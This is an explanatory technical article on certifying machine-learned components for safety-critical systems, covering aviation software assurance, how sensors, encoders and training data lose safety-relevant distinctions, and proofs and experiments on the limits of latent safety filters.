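# Certifying learned components when safety-critical distinctions are missing from their input

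## What certification asks and where a distinction can be lost

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can injure people, damage the environment or have other catastrophic consequences. Examples in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) include flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and radiation therapy machines. A safety-critical function is a task within such a system, such as braking when an obstacle blocks the track. For decades, programmers wrote the software for these functions by hand. Engineers now want to use learned components for some of them. These are programs, usually neural networks, whose behavior comes from examples instead of written instructions. A learned component can recognize a runway or a pedestrian, which nobody knows how to do with written rules. But it can also respond the same way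 to two situations that require opposite actions, and the usual evidence for safety does not show when this will happen.

### What certification asks for

No engineered system has zero risk. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and engineers call a system safe when its risk stays below the level that society tolerates for that use. In certification, a responsible body examines the evidence and finds that a system meets the rules that apply to it. Aviation authorities approve aircraft together with their equipment, and in rail an independent assessor reviews the safety argument before approval. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that no authority certifies individual pieces of car equipment, but a new model has to meet national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily adopt the functional-safety standard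 ISO 26262. The paper uses the word "certification" for all of these, with or without an outside authority.

Aviation has the most explicit targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects the designers of an airliner to identify the ways its functions can fail, called "failure conditions", and sort them by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, gives order-of-magnitude limits on how often each kind may occur. A major failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous one, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people on board, may occur once in ten million flight hours. A catastrophic one, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the airplane, may occur once in a billion flight hours.

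That last figure came from dividing an overall accident rate among possible failures. In the 1960s, during work on the Concorde, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated probability alone where experience indicates that the condition can occur.

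Such a rate suits parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can measure how often a pump or a relay fails. A software mistake has no comparable rate, because it is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Engineers also cannot test long enough to confirm the target, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For complex systems that are impossible or impractical to test exhaustively, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and testing. Its rigor rises with the severity of the possible failure, from level E for functions with no safety effect to level A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

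### From requirement to line of code

DO-178C, the standard that sets out this process for airborne software, centers on traceability. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, each system requirement that software will fulfill leads to one or more high-level software requirements, which lead to low-level requirements and then to source code. Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement, and so must tests.

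Suppose an airliner has to warn its crew when it descends below 500 feet with the wheels up. The high-level software requirement names the alert and its two conditions. The low-level requirements specify which signals the program compares and how often, and a few lines of code carry out the comparison. Testers then try altitudes just above and just below 500 feet, with the wheels up and with the wheels down. Structural coverage analysis records which parts of the code these tests have run. Level A software undergoes an especially rigorous form of this analysis. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the purpose is either to show that the tests were adequate or to give engineers the data to refine them. A line that no test runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for.

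The position of the wheels appears by name here in the requirement, the code and the tests. A reviewer who reads "wheels up" can ask which sensor reports it, and a project without such a sensor would stop there.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

To build a learned component, engineers typically collect examples, label each with the right answer and run an optimization program. The program adjusts the component's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels well enough. Delseny and colleagues write that data determine the component's behavior, whereas instructions determine it in a conventional program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes the consequences. Nobody can look at a weight and name the requirement it serves. Structural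 coverage is also less useful, because every neuron in a network takes some part in every answer, so a single test case can produce 100 percent coverage.

Part of the traditional chain from requirements to code still applies to learned components. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies DO-178C to the code that runs the model and treats the trained weights as a "parameter data item", a set of values separate from the code. Requirements then trace to the model's arithmetic, and the evidence can show that the onboard computer carries out that arithmetic faithfully. The trace does not establish whether the arithmetic gives the right weight for the helicopter.

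The statistical step in developing a neural network is training, which turns a stated intention and a set of examples into weights. Once the weights are frozen, the network can return the same output for the same input every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of such models as neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) nevertheless attributes the break partly to non-deterministic output. It quotes the statement in CoDANN II, an earlier report on neural networks in aviation, that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". That is true of the link, but it does not show that the output is non-deterministic. Training also fits poorly with aviation standards, which prescribe documents and gates phase by phase, because machine learning proceeds by repeated rounds of data collection and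 retraining. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a recurring challenge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with the concept of learning assurance, which means planned evidence that a model was trained and tested adequately.

A learned component can therefore lack a distinction that a conventional program would have to name, without any gap appearing in the certification documents. Finding where the distinction was lost requires tracing a decision from the state of the world to the resulting action.

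### One decision, step by step

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C, and the arm could lift the pan away.

The path starts with the state of the world, which includes the temperature of the wax, the height of the pan, the heat left in the plate and the light in the room. A sensor turns some of this into data. A color camera, for example, records only how much red, green and blue light arrives at each point of the picture. Fixed preprocessing, such as cropping or shrinking the picture, may follow. The observation is the resulting data, before any learned processing.

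The encoder comes next. It is the part of a learned model that turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, called the representation or, in some papers, the latent. Every later decision depends on this list. The reduction can be large. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies a ball that a planning program steers through a simulated maze. Each observation consists of two 64-by-64-pixel pictures, with 12,288 color values each, and four numbers for the ball's position and velocity. The planner's encoder turns all of this into 192 numbers.

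A classifier computes a score for safe or unsafe from the representation. In the pan experiment, the score also depends on a learned forecast of where the current action leads. A final rule compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to leave the pan on the plate or lift it. In the notation of Mootz and colleagues, the sensors *g* map a state *x* to the observation *y* = *g*(*x*), and the encoder *E* maps the observation to the representation *z* = *E*(*y*). The action depends on the state only through *z*.

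A safety-relevant distinction is a difference between two situations that changes which action is safe. If one pan is a few degrees below the limit and another is a few degrees above it, only the first can safely stay on the plate for another moment. The color of a pan's handle is also a difference, but a component can ignore it without harm. Relevance also depends on the available actions. Ice on the road matters to a car that is about to brake, but not to the same car in a garage.

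An ordinary camera picks up only indirect signs of temperature, such as melted wax. The robot failed to prevent overheating in 85 percent of trials when it had only that camera, but succeeded in all 20 trials when it also had an infrared camera.

### Three ways a distinction goes missing

In the simplest kind of loss, the sensor never captures the distinction. The pan comes close to this, and an opaque bottle, also from Kim and colleagues, is a purer example. Before the robot tips the bottle, no picture of the outside shows whether there is rice in it. More training on the same pictures cannot help, because they are identical with or without rice. The designers have to add a sensor that responds to the missing quantity or keep the system out of situations where it matters.

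In the maze, a block stands somewhere in the ball's way, in a different place from one run to the next. The camera picture shows where the block is, but the planner's encoder produces almost the same numbers wherever it stands. The encoder learned mainly to predict its own next representation, without any safety labels. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so that the same push on the ball is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A safety filter that used the planner's representation distinguished none of the pairs. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, distinguished most of them from the same pictures. A separate encoder cannot recover a distinction that the sensor missed, because every encoder gives two states the same representation if their observations are the same.

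The third kind of loss starts in the training data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Its pictures showed the animals well enough, but snow appeared with the bear label so often that the system could score well without learning much about the animals. The encoder may even keep the animal's shape, and the classifier after it may still give it too little weight. In the maze, by contrast, the block's position did vary in the data and affected which pushes were safe. The remedy for the bears is more varied data, with bears on grass and dogs in snow, but somebody has to think to include them. Nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs, so data always remain an incomplete specification of what a component should do.

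| How the distinction goes missing | Example | Remedy open to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor never delivers it | A color camera cannot see whether an opaque bottle is full, and gives only weak signs of an overheating pan | Add a sensor that responds to the missing quantity, or restrict where the system operates |
| The encoder discards it | The camera picture shows the block in the maze, but the representation does not hold it | Retrain the encoder, or add a second one that learns from safety labels |
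| The training data never make it matter | Snow in the background stands in for the difference between a bear and a dog | Collect data in which the distinction varies independently of the background |

Real cases may not fit a single row. The pan is only partly a sensor problem because melted wax is visible, and Kim and colleagues could improve safety with only the ordinary camera in operation by using infrared pictures during training. It still makes sense to check the sensor first, since money spent on data or retraining is wasted if the observation lacks the distinction altogether.

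None of the three requires anything to break. The camera works, the code meets its requirements, and the weights are the ones that training produced. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which the filter always reports safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The filter's model of how the representation changes has no error for a monitor to find. A failure-rate budget for broken parts does not count such an event. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

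Two situations that call for different actions may reach a learned component as the same input, or as inputs it never learned to tell apart. The question for certification is therefore what can be certified about the component itself and what has to come from the rest of the system.

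## Why no classifier can separate situations that reach it as the same input

If two situations produce the same input, a classifier computes the same answer for both. When an action is safe in one situation and hazardous in the other, that answer is wrong for one of them. This is true of every classifier, regardless of the network's size or how long it was trained.

### One answer per fiber

All the world states that produce the same representation form a fiber. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is safe in one of its states and hazardous in another. They prove that any rule that reads only the representation and the proposed action makes a mistake somewhere on such a fiber. The proof has three steps:

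1. Take two states *x* and *x′* on the same fiber. By definition, both produce the same representation *z*.
2. The rule *r* receives *z* and the proposed action *u* in both cases, so it returns the same answer, *r*(*z*, *u*), in both.
3. If the fiber is contaminated for *u*, choose the states so that *u* is safe in *x* and hazardous in *x′*. Accepting the action is then a mistake in *x′*, and refusing it is a mistake in *x*.

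The proof holds for any kind of rule *r*. The rule can be a neural network, a lookup table or a vote among ten networks that all read the same representation. It can also be a monitor that compares the representation with the model's forecast, because that comparison uses only representations and actions. A stricter threshold cannot separate the two states either, because it can only move both from "accept" to "refuse" together.

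A rule that decides at random can be right in both states by chance, but it must accept with the same probability *q* in each. It then misses the hazard with probability *q* and refuses the safe case with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always add up to one.

### What a better encoder can recover

A sensor fiber is the set of all states that produce a given observation. The encoder gives equal observations equal representations, so *g*(*x*) = *g*(*x′*) implies *E*(*g*(*x*)) = *E*(*g*(*x′*)). The encoder can therefore merge sensor fibers but cannot split them, which makes every encoder fiber a union of complete sensor fibers.

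Suppose the robot is about to tip the opaque bottle. This is hazardous only if the bottle contains rice and there is no cup underneath to catch it. The camera picture shows whether there is a cup, but not whether there is rice in the bottle.

| State of the world | Tipping the bottle | Camera picture | Fiber if the encoder drops the cup | Fiber if the encoder keeps the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
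| Rice, cup | Safe | Cup | A | B |
| No rice, cup | Safe | Cup | A | B |
| Rice, no cup | Hazardous | No cup | A | C |
| No rice, no cup | Safe | No cup | A | C |

An encoder that discards information about the cup puts all four states on one contaminated fiber, A. An encoder that keeps this information splits A into two fibers, B and C. Fiber B still mixes full and empty bottles, which is harmless because tipping is safe in either case. Fiber C is still contaminated, and no encoder can split it because its two states produce identical pictures. To separate them, the designers would need another sensor, such as a scale under the bottle.

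*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates an upper bound on how well a robot can do a task with a given sensor. The bound holds for every control program, regardless of its design, training or computing power. It depends on how much information the sensor provides about the state of the world and on how well the robot could do the task with no sensor. One motivation for the work is the debate over whether self-driving cars with only cameras face a minimum collision rate that no software can reduce.

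### What a contaminated fiber costs

Suppose a component has to accept or refuse an action in 10,000 situations, and the action is hazardous in 200 of them and safe in the rest. 5,000 of the situations, including 150 of the hazardous ones, produce the same representation. Suppose also that the component gets the other 5,000 right, so every mistake comes from the shared representation.

If the component accepts the action for the shared representation, it is right in 98.5 percent of situations, but its 150 mistakes are all missed hazards, out of 200 hazards in total, so it misses 75 percent of them. If it refuses, it catches every hazard but turns away 4,850 of the 9,800 safe cases, or 49.5 percent. The 98.5 percent accuracy means little here, because a component that accepted every action would catch no hazards and still be right 98 percent of the time.

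Choosing at random only gives mixtures of these two results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that choosing between two rules with a biased coin toss produces a weighted average of their error rates. On a graph of missed hazards against refused safe cases, these mixtures lie on the straight line between the two rules.

| Decision for the shared representation | Hazards missed | Safe cases refused | Accuracy |
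|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 75% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Refuse half the time | 37.5% | 24.7% | 75% |
| Refuse 13 times out of 15 | 10% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Always refuse | 0% | 49.5% | 51.5% |

To make as few mistakes as possible, a rule should give whichever answer is right more often for each representation. The textbook derives this "minimum error rule" from a count of sea snails. Someone who has to guess the sex of a snail from the number of rings on its shell should guess "male" for seven rings if most seven-ringed snails are male. The guess is wrong for all the seven-ringed females, and nothing in the ring count can prevent that. For a safety decision, the smallest achievable error rate is

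minimum error = Σ over *z* of *p*(*z*) · min( P(safe | *z*), P(hazard | *z*) )

Here *p*(*z*) is the share of situations that produce the representation *z*. The two probabilities in the brackets are the shares of safe and hazardous cases among those situations, and "min" picks the smaller one. In the example, the shared representation contributes 0.5 × min(0.97, 0.03) = 0.015, and the others contribute nothing. The result is the 1.5 percent error rate of the component that always accepts.

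This formula gives a missed hazard and a needless refusal equal weight. If a miss is worse, the best rule multiplies the numbers of hazardous and safe cases by how bad it is to get each kind wrong, then compares the results. Refusing the shared representation is better once a miss is more than 4,850 ÷ 150, or about 32, times as bad as a needless refusal. A collision is usually far more than 32 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, so a cautious designer would refuse and lose nearly half of the safe cases.

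### Why more processing does not lower the minimum

Further processing, such as sharpening the picture or adding layers to the network, cannot reduce this error, because processing a signal cannot add information about its source. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove the corresponding result for classifiers with two possible answers: the best possible classifier for the processed data is never more accurate than the best possible classifier for the raw data.

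Suppose one observation occurs in 900 safe cases and 100 hazards, and another occurs in 20 safe cases and 80 hazards. The best rule accepts the first and refuses the second, which makes 100 + 20 = 120 mistakes. If an encoder merges the two observations, the merged observation occurs in 920 safe cases and 180 hazards. The best rule then accepts it and makes 180 mistakes. Merging observations never reduces the best rule's number of mistakes, though it can leave the number unchanged.

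Some merging is harmless. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) points out that processing can lose information without affecting classification. But a merger that leaves the minimum error rate unchanged can still lose information that matters for safety. Suppose one observation occurs in 1,000 safe cases and no hazards, and another in 60 safe cases and 40 hazards. Accepting every case gives the fewest mistakes, 40, both before and after the two are merged, so an accuracy test would show no difference. Before the merger, however, a cautious filter could catch all 40 hazards by refusing 60 safe cases. Afterwards, it would have to refuse 1,060 safe cases to catch them all.

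An encoder can bring a real classifier closer to the minimum error, although it cannot lower that minimum. The inequality concerns the best possible classifier, while a real one has to learn from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of points, each scattered around its own center in a high-dimensional space. Their classifier estimates the centers from the training examples and assigns each new point to the nearer center. They prove that for any finite number of examples, some form of processing makes this classifier more accurate. The processing they construct removes dimensions that contain only scatter and preserves the distance between the centers.

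### How many safe cases a cautious filter must refuse

The minimum-error formula requires probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Engineers instead have logs of situations, the actions taken and whether each situation ended safely. A log of camera pictures will hardly ever contain two cases with exactly the same representation, because the numbers in the representation vary continuously. Such a log therefore usually cannot show a contaminated fiber directly, even if it contains nearly identical cases with opposite outcomes.

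Mootz and colleagues group similar representations and similar actions into cells. The cells must include actions because the same state can be safe under one push and hazardous under another. The overlap is the share of logged safe cases whose cell also contains a logged hazard. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse at least this share of the logged safe cases.

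Let cell *j* contain *a*ⱼ safe cases and *b*ⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no logged hazard must refuse every cell in which *b*ⱼ is at least 1. Because it makes one decision per cell, it also refuses all *a*ⱼ safe cases there. It therefore refuses at least as many safe cases as the sum of *a*ⱼ over these cells. The overlap is this sum divided by the total number of safe cases. A filter that refuses only these cells accepts no logged hazard and refuses exactly this share, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe cases that such a filter can refuse.

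In the worked example, suppose that the shared representation forms one cell and that every other cell contains only safe cases or only hazards. The overlap is then 4,850 ÷ 9,800, or 49.5 percent, as in the last row of the table. It would be the same if the shared cell contained one hazard instead of 150, because the theorem allows no misses.

The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If one cell covers everything, a single hazard brings the overlap to 100 percent, while if every cell contains only one case, the overlap is zero. The overlap is therefore useful mainly for comparing encoders at the same resolution, as Mootz and colleagues do with three encoders in their maze. A trained classifier reads the representation itself and can give different answers within a cell, so the overlap does not strictly limit it. The theorem covers only logged hazards, so a new hazard can still appear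 in a cell that the filter accepts.

### What the argument leaves open

The proof about fibers applies only when two representations are exactly equal. If they differ even in the last decimal place, some function can tell them apart, but a trained classifier may fail to. The maze filter could not distinguish the paired scenes, although the two scenes of a typical pair differed slightly in the planner's representation. They were about a hundred thousand times closer together than scenes from different pairs.

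Separating such close neighbors requires a score that changes very steeply. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes lie at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can label every example correctly and keep its answer the same within a distance *r* of each one. The classifier's score changes by at most 1/*r* per unit of distance. If the gap between the classes becomes a thousand times smaller, this bound on the steepness becomes a thousand times larger, and the disturbance that the classifier can tolerate shrinks in proportion to the gap.

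Sensor noise makes situations with similar inputs even harder to separate, because the same situation produces slightly different readings each time. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), any test between two sources of data will sometimes be wrong unless the sources produce essentially no readings in common. Suppose the readings for a safe case and a hazard follow bell curves of the same width, and the test's threshold is halfway between their centers. If the centers are two standard deviations apart, the test misclassifies each about 16 percent of the time. If they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the error rate is 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

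A classifier can also abstain from answering. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) studies classifiers that must keep two error rates below separate limits, such as the share of hazards missed and the share of safe cases refused. If the classifier must always answer, reducing one rate generally raises the other. Abstaining makes it possible to meet both limits but leaves a share of cases unanswered. In the worked example, abstaining on the shared representation would remove every mistake but leave half of all decisions to someone or something else.

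Whether abstaining helps depends on who or what takes over. Kalan and colleagues mention a medical system that refers uncertain patients to a specialist. The specialist can order another test to obtain information that the system did not have. A car on a motorway cannot wait for more information in this way, because it keeps moving while it abstains. If its only fallback is to stop, abstaining amounts to refusing, and the 49.5 percent of safe cases are lost again.

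Sometimes the system can obtain the missing information itself. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) had a robot cross an area with forbidden zones without knowing exactly where it started. It worked out its position by bumping into walls and detecting the impacts. They argue that such a robot must first reduce its uncertainty, because otherwise it can't reliably stay safe or confirm that it has reached its goal. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) applies a related idea to a safety monitor, which chooses what to sense to predict whether a system will stay safe over the next *k* steps. The fiber argument still applies to each decision, but the new observation can separate states that previously shared a fiber. The exploratory action also has to be safe in all of those states, so bumping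 into walls may be an option for a slow robot but not for a car.

A well-chosen action can make the distinction unnecessary. Majumdar and colleagues analyze a standard problem in which a robot starts somewhere in a row of five positions, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. If the robot starts between the goal and the lava, a step to the right is fatal, but if it starts to the left of the goal, it has to go right. The fixed sequence left, right, right leads to the goal from every starting position without any sensor, because the robot stays put when it reaches the goal or tries to go past the left-hand end. Since contamination always concerns a particular action, designers can look for an action that is safe in every state on the fiber. For a vehicle, this may be driving slowly enough to stop in time whether or not the road is icy, though the journey will take longer.

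A component can use earlier inputs as well as the current one. Two situations that produce the same input now may have produced different inputs a few seconds ago, and a danger that no single image shows may affect how the images change over time.

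## What past inputs can reveal about a hidden danger

Two photographs of a moving car, taken a known time apart, show its speed, which a single photograph does not. Many learned controllers use past inputs similarly. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), they commonly either read the last few observations together (frame stacking) or carry a summary from step to step in a recurrent neural network. Control engineers more often compute an explicit estimate of the hidden state and update it with each new reading, as the Kalman filter does. All these methods work only if the hidden quantity affects the readings at some point.

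### Observability and detectability

A system is observable if its readings over some period, together with the actions, determine its starting state. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give the example of a particle that swings back and forth while a sensor reads only its position. Suppose a full swing takes two seconds and the particle is at the center at the first reading. That reading does not show its speed. If the particle is 10 cm away at the next reading, half a second later, it must have crossed the center at about 31 cm per second. But if the sensor takes one reading per second, the particle is at the center at every reading, whatever its speed.

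A longer record would not help in that case. Dahleh and colleagues show this for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values and the actions. If the state has *n* variables and a difference between two starting states does not appear in the first *n* readings, it will not appear in any later reading.

A controller often doesn't need full observability. Peet's *Observability* defines a weaker property, detectability, which requires only that the readings reveal every unstable part of the state. A part is unstable if a small disturbance in it grows unless the controller corrects it. In a detectable system, any part of the state that the readings don't reveal dies out by itself. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) applies detectability to learned encoders. It covers linear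 systems in which the sensors reveal the whole state and the actions can correct every unstable part. A controller that remembers all past representations can stabilize such a system if and only if the system is still detectable from the representation.

Computing an aircraft's altitude from accelerometers alone fails this test. Gravity weakens slightly with height, so a program whose altitude estimate is too high subtracts too little gravity from the readings. It then infers an upward acceleration that does not exist, which raises the estimate further. GlobalSpec's *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration* derives the exponential growth of this error. The error does not affect the accelerometer readings, so aircraft correct the estimate with a separate measurement of air pressure.

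### A danger that leaves no trace

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a very small system with a hidden danger. Its state consists of two variables, and the encoder keeps *x*₁ and drops *x*₂. The variables change as follows:

rate of change of *x*₁ = *u* + *c* · *x*₂

rate of change of *x*₂ = *b* · *x*₁ − *a* · *x*₂

Here *u* is the action, and *c* sets how strongly the hidden variable affects the visible one. The hidden variable tends to shrink if *a* is positive and to grow if *a* is negative. True safety is *h* = (1 − *x*₁) − ℓ · *x*₂, where ℓ is the harm per unit of the hidden variable. The system is safe as long as *h* is not negative.

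Suppose *c* is 0, so the hidden variable never affects the visible one. Suppose also that *a* is −0.5, so the hidden variable grows at a rate of 0.5 per second, and that ℓ is 1. The controller does nothing, and the visible variable starts at zero and stays there. True safety is 1 − *x*₂. If the hidden variable also starts at zero, it stays there and true safety remains 1. If it starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.01 · e^(0.5*t*) after *t* seconds. Safety is lost when it reaches 1, after 2 · ln 100, or about 9.2, seconds.

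| Time (seconds) | Hidden variable | True safety | Representation | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.03 | −3.03 | 0 | 0 |

A starting value ten times smaller would delay the failure by only 4.6 seconds.

Mootz and colleagues prove that no monitor of representations and actions can detect this failure. The proof extends the argument about fibers from single inputs to whole histories:

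1. The hidden variable does not affect the visible one, so the representation is the same in the safe run and the unsafe run as long as the actions are the same.
2. The controller reads only the representation, so it takes the same actions in both runs.
3. At every moment, the monitor has therefore received the same record in both runs and gives the same answer, although one run is safe and the other is not.

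Neither storing the entire record nor checking the model's forecasts helps the monitor. The model predicts that *x*₁ changes at the rate *u*, which is exactly right in both runs, so the model error stays at zero before and after the failure.

Trying different actions would not expose the hidden variable either. In a linear system, the choice of actions does not affect whether two starting states can be distinguished. The robot that located itself by bumping into walls could learn from its actions because hitting a wall is nonlinear.

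A more cautious safety score does not solve the problem. Mootz and colleagues call a score a certificate if it depends only on the representation and never exceeds true safety in any reachable state. In this system, the hidden variable can grow without limit while the representation stays at zero, so true safety at that representation has no lower limit and no finite score can be a certificate. As in the maze, the designers would have to retrain the encoder or add a second one.

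### Hidden dangers that a system can handle

The failure requires a variable that is invisible, unstable and able to cause unlimited harm. If it lacks any of these properties, the designers may be able to recover it or put a limit on the harm.

Suppose first that the hidden variable is stable. In another example from the same paper, the visible variable stays at 0.5, *b* is 1, ℓ is 0.5 and the hidden variable starts between −0.5 and 0.8. A score of 1 − *x*₁ stays at 0.5 whatever the hidden variable does. If *a* is 0.8, the hidden variable drifts toward 0.625 and never exceeds 0.8, so true safety never falls below 0.1. If *a* is 0.25, the hidden variable settles at 2 and true safety falls to −0.5. Stability therefore limits the harm, but the system can still become unsafe.

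A monitor can recover a hidden variable from the record if that variable affects the visible one. When *c* is not zero, the monitor can compute *x*₂ by subtracting *u* from the rate of change of *x*₁ and dividing by *c*. The division magnifies measurement errors when *c* is small. If the measured rate is off by 0.01, the estimate of *x*₂ is off by 0.1 when *c* is 0.1, and by 10 when *c* is 0.001. In the first example, a hidden value just above 1 was already unsafe, so an error of 10 would make the estimate useless.

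Engineers can infer ice on an aircraft from how its sensor readings change over time. *Testing of an indirect ice detection methodology* (Deiler, 2024) describes a system that does this with only the sensors found on all modern airliners and business jets. Ice adds drag, so an icy aircraft gains less speed or height than a clean one with the same engine thrust. The system calculates how fast the aircraft's total energy is changing, compares this with a reference for the clean aircraft and converts the difference into extra drag. In flight tests in early 2023, a business jet flew through natural icing with the alarm threshold set at 10 percent of its zero-lift drag, which is the drag that remains when the wings produce no lift.

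Dirt, repairs and engine wear also reduce performance, but much more slowly than ice, so the system distinguishes them by how fast performance drops. Short disturbances are harder to separate from ice. Turbulence, maneuvers and measurement noise made the apparent drag in the jet's unfiltered data from ice-free flights range from below zero to about four times its true value.

The harm may also be limited even if the hidden variable grows without limit. Mootz and colleagues replace *x*₂ in the formula for true safety with tanh(*x*₂), which never exceeds 1. If ℓ is 0.5, the hidden variable can reduce true safety by at most 0.5. A controller that keeps the visible variable at or below 0.5 therefore keeps the system safe, even though the hidden variable keeps growing unseen.

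### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

To use such a limit, designers have to know how large it is. Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state on each fiber and define the fiber defect as how far true safety can fall from that state to another reachable state on the same fiber:

*D*(*z*) = largest value of [*h*(reference state) − *h*(*x*)] over all reachable states *x* on the fiber of *z*

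In the stable example with *a* = 0.8, let the reference state be the one with *x*₂ = 0. True safety is 0.5 there and 0.1 in the worst reachable state, so the defect is 0.4. In the system that fails without a trace, the defect is infinite.

The defect is one of two margins needed to carry a safety score over from the representation to the physical system. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived the other, which covers errors in the model, in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Suppose the controller uses the model to keep the score from falling faster than *α* times its current value. The score can then fall only slowly when it is close to zero, and must rise when it is below zero.

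The model's estimate of how fast the representation changes may be off by up to *γ*, and the score changes by at most *L* per unit of the representation. The real score can therefore fall faster than the controller is designed to allow, by up to *L* · *γ*. Once the score is *L* · *γ* ÷ *α* below zero, the controller's correction is large enough to cancel this error, and the score cannot fall further. For example, with *L* = 0.8, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 4, that point is 0.2 below zero.

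True safety can be lower than the score by up to the fiber defect. Adding the two margins gives the transfer bound:

true safety ≥ −(*L* · *γ* ÷ *α* + *D*ₘₐₓ)

*D*ₘₐₓ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The bound requires the score to start no lower than the first margin allows and never to exceed true safety at a reference state. Because the bound is negative, it limits how unsafe the system can become but does not guarantee safety. To guarantee it, the designers have to subtract both margins from the score and check that the controller can still enforce the stricter version. A perfect model removes the first margin but leaves the second unchanged.

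Mootz and colleagues show that for linear systems, under some technical conditions, the second margin is finite exactly when true safety does not depend on any hidden variable that grows. This requirement is weaker than detectability because it allows hidden variables to grow if they don't affect safety. Engineers who know the system's equations can check this requirement before they train a controller.

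The defect is hard to use without such equations because it requires the true state and a graded measure of safety. In their maze study, Mootz and colleagues used the overlap instead because they had only labels for safe and unsafe. With such labels, a single contaminated fiber sets the defect to one, so it cannot be used to tell which of two flawed encoders is better.

### The cart-pole experiment

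*Latent Safety Filters* estimates both margins for a simulated cart that balances a pole. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The track extends 2 meters to each side of the center, and true safety falls from 1 at the center to 0 at either end.

Mootz and colleagues first tried an encoder that keeps only the two numbers for the pole. They started two runs with the same tilt, one with the cart at rest in the center and the other with the cart 1.5 meters from it and moving at 0.5 meters per second. The representations and model errors were identical throughout, but the carts left opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8.

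They then trained 30 ordinary encoders to compress the four numbers into two. The training rewarded imitation of an expert controller and accurate forecasts of the representation. They trained another 30 encoders on the same data with an added penalty if the cart's position could not be recovered from the representation. The two groups imitated the expert equally well.

| | Ordinary encoders | Encoders trained to preserve safety information |
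|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the recovered cart position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error (range) | 0.96 (0.23 to 2.27) | 1.29 (0.38 to 3.49) |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The estimated bound counted as usable if the highest possible safety score exceeded the sum of the two margins. Otherwise, the bound cannot be used to show that any state is safe. A defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 meters of cart position, most of the distance from the center to the end of the track. The estimated defects of encoders with a usable bound did not overlap with those of encoders without one. Model error did not separate the two groups, and it was higher on average among encoders with a usable bound.

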